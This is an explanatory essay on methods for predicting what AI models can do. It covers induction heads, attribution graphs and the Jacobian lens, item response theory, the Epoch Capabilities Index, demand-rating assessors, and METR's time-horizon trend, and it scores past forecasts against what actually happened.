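The best-known link between a circuit and an ability in language models involves induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied them in 34 transformers. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the position after it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace" the next time "Ada"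 appears. The circuit works even on random sequences, so it does not depend on memorized phrases.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period.

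A deeper change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could explain why the circuit and in-context learning appear at the same time, so the researchers also altered the models directly. One-layer models normally can't form the circuit because the second head needs the first head's output. The researchers modified the attention mechanism to give each position information about the previous token, which the first head normally provides. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

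The modified one-layer models are a real, if modest, success for this approach, because the researchers used their knowledge of the circuit to predict an ability in networks they had not yet trained. The evidence for large models is much weaker, because the team did not remove heads from its full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training. In-context learning, as defined here, is also an average over all kinds of text, so measuring it does not show which tasks a model can learn from examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which is mainly responsible for learning tasks from examples, so an ability can persist while its mechanism changes.

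### Attribution graphs

Large models have too many components to study one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps behind individual answers from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. The replacement uses 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any one input, as in a sparse autoencoder.

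For each prompt, the researchers kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added error terms to correct for what the replacement model failed to reproduce. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The result is an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

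The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, so the model had not just memorised it from a similar sentence. When Lindsey's team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

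The swap is good evidence that this model looks up a state and then its capital on this prompt. It suggests the model could answer similar questions about other cities, but each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

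### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper approach is to translate the middle layers of a model into words. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates what the remaining layers would do on average. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The lens uses the matrix

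$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts. They multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

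For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

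The lens can also show work that a tester would miss by looking only at the output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", though the model wrote only the sentence.

Many computations bypass the words that the lens can read. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic's team say they cannot tell in advance which computations will pass through these directions. A model may therefore have an ability that the readout doesn't show.

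The lens also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add very noisy derivatives to the average. They introduced a version that largely discards those derivatives and shows intermediate steps more reliably. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the original lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's team did not know whether small models have the same internal organisation.

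Even a perfect readout would leave out part of the mechanism. James Golden points out in a forum comment that the lens finds a model's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. For example, we can know that a model represents "spider" without knowing when it will fail to identify the animal.

### What a forecast for a frontier model would need

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can fix bugs in a program it has never seen. The model has to read the code, find the fault, plan a change, write it and respond to failed tests, all of which takes thousands of tokens. An attribution graph might explain one of those tokens. To predict success, the developer would need to know which mechanisms each step uses, which inputs they fail on, and how the rest of the model behaves when that happens.

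The account would also have to be quantitative, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Finding a circuit for every step would not show which rate is closer to the model's actual reliability. The researchers would have to measure how reliable each circuit is and check the resulting forecast on tasks they hadn't used to build it.

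Forecasting an ability before training ends is harder still. Developers would need internal measures that don't depend on studying the finished model, and a rule for how much a measure must change before the ability appears. They would also have to keep checking their explanation of the mechanism, since it may be correct at one point in training and wrong later.

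## The case for tests designed to predict performance on new tasks

If we know that a high jumper clears 1.90 metres about half the time, we can expect success at 1.70 and failure at 2.10, even if the jumper has never tried either height. We can predict this without knowing how muscles work. Knowing only that the jumper cleared the bar on 60% of attempts is little help, because that figure depends on how high the bar was each time.

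Researchers who design predictive tests want AI evaluation to work the same way. An average score depends on the questions as much as on the model. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, which got 62% of a set of natural science questions right. Repeating the hardest questions in that set 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, even though the model had not changed. An estimate of its ability on the same scale as question difficulty would stay the same.

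### Item response theory

The standard way to put abilities and difficulties on one scale is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and predicts the chance of a correct answer:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The table applies the formula to two models and three questions.

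| Question | Difficulty $b$ | Discrimination $a$ | Model A ($\theta=0$) | Model B ($\theta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| Expected score | | | 34% | 66% |

Question 2 separates the models best, because it has a high discrimination and its difficulty lies between their abilities.

In practice, researchers start with a record of right and wrong answers and look for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make it most likely. Suppose a third model gets questions 1 and 2 right and question 3 wrong. The probability of this result is 12% if the model's ability is 0, 53% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2. The best estimate is about 1.3. On a fourth question with $b=1$ and $a=1$, the model would then have a 57% chance of success. (A real estimate would need far more than three answers.)

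It is hard to know $b$ for the fourth question. The standard method estimates $b$ from other models' answers, so it can predict how another model will do on a question that models have already answered, but not how any model will do on a question that no model has answered.

*CWE-bench* (2026) tests AI agents (models that use tools and work in many steps) on 250 security tasks. It uses the simplest version of the theory, which gives every task the same discrimination. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest. On a task where the strongest group's predicted chance is 50%, the other groups' chances are about 32% and 18%. Even the best agent has a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the tasks. But every agent had already tried every task, so these figures summarise known results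 and do not test a forecast.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and treats a model's score as the probability $P$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

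Suppose an old model scored 50% on an old benchmark and a new model scored 50% on a harder one. A third model scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the harder one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and 2 units below that of the harder one. The new model's ability is therefore 4 units above the old model's.

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the index combines 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if it has results on at least four. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score among the 248 models it tracks is 173. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as a rise from 100 to 110.

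Small differences between scores may be noise. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so o3's lead is uncertain.

To forecast a score, a user has to combine the index value with the curve for the benchmark in question. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has a value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Models with the same value can also have different strengths. On Epoch AI's *Phi-4* page, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o are both at 129. From the index alone, a user would predict that the two models score equally on each test. But Phi-4 scored 65% on hard mathematics problems to GPT-4o's 50%, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher on MMLU, 88% to 85%. A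 task outside the index has no curve until several models have tried it.

The index is more reliable as a guide to a model's overall strength. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Epoch AI warns that the index can overrate models optimised for particular benchmarks and underrate specialised models that are very good in one field.

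Users may also find the units of Epoch's index hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that time horizons, a related measure, express ability in human working time. The index has no such outside reference, which lets it combine so many kinds of test.

### Rating what a question demands

To predict success on a new question, a forecaster has to judge its difficulty before any model tries it. Zhou and colleagues do this by rating the text of the question on 18 scales, because a question can be hard in one way and easy in another. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge.

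The other two scales measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. They help to separate a model's ability from the effects of memorisation and question length. For example, a model is more likely to make a mistake in ten simple sums than in one, although ten take no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth rating, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

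Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+". A classic puzzle about where someone will look for an object moved behind their back might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, the team chose the levels with a rule of thumb in mind: about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They left proper calibration to future work.

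GPT-4o rates the questions. For each scale, it receives a description of every level with three examples, reasons step by step and gives a whole number. It produced almost 290,000 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five members of the team rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters were co-authors, so people who had not helped develop the scales might agree less. As a rater, DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as GPT-4o, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less with the human ratings and led to somewhat worse predictions.

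Another team could have chosen different scales. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, argues that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers test how well the scales predict success. In the original study, six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18. The exact list is therefore less important for forecasting, but accurate forecasts are also weak evidence for 18 separate abilities.

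### Drawing a model's ability profile

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to these rates and took the area under it as the model's ability, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability for knowledge of natural science, based on 3,785 questions, was 4.3. A model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

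Comparing a model's ability profile with a test's demands can explain results that look contradictory. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 respectively. A typical GSM8K question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

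A model's profile depends only on its own results, whereas in item response theory, adding new models can change the estimates for every model. The ADeLe Team criticises Epoch's index for this and for reducing ability to one number. It also objects to methods that infer a list of abilities from differences between models, because a skill that every model has, or that every model lacks, produces no differences. Of three studies that used such methods, one found three underlying abilities, another found two, and the third found one.

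These criticisms matter most for predicting performance on individual questions. A single number can still summarize well which models are stronger overall, as the 0.95 correlation suggests. Both approaches need a finished model to test, so neither can replace scaling laws when a developer is planning a new one.

### Assessors

An assessor is a model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a given input, without running that other model. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 language models, using questions with known results for that language model. Each assessor takes a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability of success. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns directly from the ratings and results, so it does not need the ability profile.

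They compared the assessor that used ratings with two that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses an average of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings). The other is Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the full question. The assessor that used ratings took about 4 seconds to train per language model, and the fine-tuned one took about 300 hours on one graphics processor.

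The table shows AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between forecasts and actual success rates. All figures are averages across language models, with more accurate models given more weight.

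| Test | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than fine-tuning for predicting which questions a model will get right, though they give more accurate probabilities. Their advantage appears on new benchmarks, where they still rank a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong about three times in four, while word vectors do worse than guessing.

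The ratings had a smaller advantage for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model and the strongest model tested, than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826 with ratings and 0.740 with fine-tuning. For o1, it was 0.710 and 0.704, so the ratings ranked the questions barely better than fine-tuning did. The ratings were still much better calibrated for o1, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 9.5 for fine-tuning.

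Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results on new benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and very few of their questions are hard enough for the best models. o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly. The researchers hypothesize that wider coverage would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level seen on familiar tasks. The ratings stop at 5, so any ability above that is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed this version in early 2025.

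The questions were also cleaner than ordinary requests. The team removed about a quarter of the original 21,996, mostly because GPT-4o flagged them as flawed or because two models' grades of GPT-4o's answers did not clearly agree. A user's request may be vague or have no clear right answer, so forecasts could be less accurate in everyday use.

### Predicting success for coding agents

An agent's success depends on more than the wording of its task. A coding agent has to find its way around a large codebase and pass tests it may not have seen. It also depends on a scaffold, the software that gives the language model its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory to this setting by giving the model and the scaffold separate abilities:

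$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-b)}}$$

If the model's ability is 0.5, the scaffold's is 0.3 and the task's difficulty is 1, the chance of success is 45%. A scaffold with an ability of 0.8 would raise it to 57%.

To estimate $b$ for a task nobody has tried, a language model rates the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. A linear formula fitted to tasks of known difficulty then converts the ratings into a difficulty. The table compares the AUROC of these forecasts with that of a baseline that uses only average success rates, and with an upper limit from a model fitted to all the results, including those to be predicted.

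| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The forecasts beat the baseline every time, but on new benchmarks they are far from the upper limit. Ge and colleagues call those forecasts a coarse first estimate.

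The language model that produced the ratings was given the reference solution and the tests, which a user would not have, as well as the problem description. When it was given only the description, AUROC fell to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, it fell to 0.710, no better than the baseline. The results are therefore more useful to someone designing a benchmark, who has the solutions, than to someone deciding whether to ask an agent to fix a new bug.

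Estimating separate abilities for the model and the scaffold works well for predicting how new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold will perform. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for such combinations was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a baseline that used each task's average success rate. The predicted abilities can also make testing cheaper, since a full run on that benchmark costs roughly $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues start from an agent's predicted ability and repeatedly choose the task whose predicted chance of success is closest to 50%, because its outcome reveals the most about the agent. Before running any tasks, their estimate was as accurate as one based on about 10 randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, random selection was just as accurate as their method.

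The method cannot forecast results for a language model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Adding the model's ability to the scaffold's may also stop working as developers train models to use particular scaffolds, because success would then also depend on how well the two suit each other.

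## Extrapolating progress over time, and how forecasts have fared

To predict what AI will be able to do in two years, forecasters usually measure the best model available at each date, draw a line through the results and extend it. They don't have the size and data of a planned model, which scaling laws require, or a finished model to test, which ability profiles require.

Models improve over time because developers spend more on chips, data and research, so the trend will continue only while those efforts keep producing gains at the same rate. Forecasters also need a measure that still works when models get much better, and most benchmarks stop being useful once the best models approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people, which has no upper limit.

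### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can mark. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The tasks are tidier than most real work. METR rates each one on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8.

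METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.

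Next, METR runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $P$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $P$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. This is item response theory with human time in place of difficulty.

When METR introduced the measure, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that its horizon was 59 minutes and that it succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 1. With that value, the curve gives the model a 92% chance of success on a five-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

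The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore implies about even odds on a two-hour task, even when the model may be certain to succeed or fail at it.

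### The trend and the November 2026 update

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. If the points lie close to a straight line, the horizon is doubling at a steady rate:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is now the number of months since then, and $d$ is the doubling time in months.

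Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Some later estimates suggested a faster pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. The estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside the old estimate's range of 129 to 211.

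Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. They also added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which publicly available models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

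The table shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. It extrapolates 20 months from one hour in March 2025, then another year from 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | November 2026, from 1 hour | November 2027, from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 hours | 89 hours |
| 5.4 months | since 2023, original tasks | 4.7 times | 13 hours | 126 hours |
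| 4.3 months | since 2023, expanded tasks | 6.9 times | 25 hours | 187 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10.1 times | 47 hours | 272 hours |

In March 2025, the best-supported trend was a doubling every seven months. Extending it would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026, too low by a factor of nearly four. The newest estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have predicted 47 hours, which is too high. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes a doubling every 4.2 months. This is compatible with the 3.6-month estimate, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through any one model and the 27-hour figure comes from new tasks. The 4.3-month rate comes closest, but METR calculated it in January 2026, so for the first half of the period it describes models that already existed.

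These rates apply to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested tasks that call for judgement, and models are improving at these too but remain weaker at them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

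A likely reason is that developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer immediately. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A 3.6-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence about when models will choose good research projects.

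### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To measure a horizon of 27 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, some of which the model fails. If four people each attempt 20 such tasks, the timing alone takes 2,160 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Kwa and colleagues add that realistic tasks of this difficulty often need marking by hand.

The task collection METR used earlier in 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few longer than eight. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable.

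Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that human working time will remain a good measure of difficulty. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people is almost impossible, but a software project that would take one person months is often a series of smaller jobs. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. If most long projects can be divided similarly, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

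### How much the results depend on the analysis

In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry tested how the choice of curve affects the horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry counted those failures as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Under METR's curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves changed the model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

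A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. Excluding the 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most other models, the same exclusion changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and that most reasonable alternatives give horizons within METR's published ranges, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

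METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the formula

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any smooth shape that never falls as tasks get longer.

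The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures tried, the new method predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% range.

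The criticism has little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. When they plotted each model's estimated ability $\alpha$ on a suitable scale, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the times it gives in minutes and hours are misleading.

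Their result is more troubling for long extrapolations, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, a small improvement in models would make the horizon jump, and if it rises steeply, the horizon would stall even as models kept improving.

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably those whose measured times were too high by chance. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

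In a forum post from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although a failure often means that the task takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. Including failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

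The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If the November result of 27 hours were off by a factor of 2.3, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this would shift the predicted date for reaching any given level by only about four months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Forecasts based on the two fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and 2.1 after two.

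The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and true horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. The choice of tasks can also affect the slope. METR's January expansion shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any change to the human times did.

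### Forecasts scored against events

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what the longest would be at the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

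Weeks later, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

So far Cotra's January forecast looks better than the correction. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her median and far below 100. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks and the year isn't over. Still, if the February figure of 12 hours had been accurate and the horizon had then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. If the horizon had started at the 7 hours measured on private tasks alone, it would have reached about 41. Cotra had warned that the February figure was noisy, but she seems to have given it too much weight.

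The writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table includes Todd's own forecasts, which were mostly higher than those of other forecasters.

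| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track in October |
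| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Among the benchmark forecasts, the one for FrontierMath was most clearly wrong. Todd expected AI to score 97% in 2030, but it came within three points of that score more than three years before then.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought too much in percentage points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding 2 points a year gives 10% three years later, but doubling each year gives 32%. (Growth has to slow as scores approach 100%.)

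The mathematics forecasts underestimated how soon AI would solve a major open problem. The 2054 estimate came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Less than two years after that survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that answers the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. His forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding a new idea. Extending the benchmark's trend would not have corrected that mistake, because the benchmark contained only problems with known answers.

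### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley put the actual figure at about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so models had made roughly half the predicted gain.

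The scenario's fastest curve for METR's horizon at 80% success was also too high. According to another comment in the same discussion, the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026, but its 80% horizon was just over one hour.

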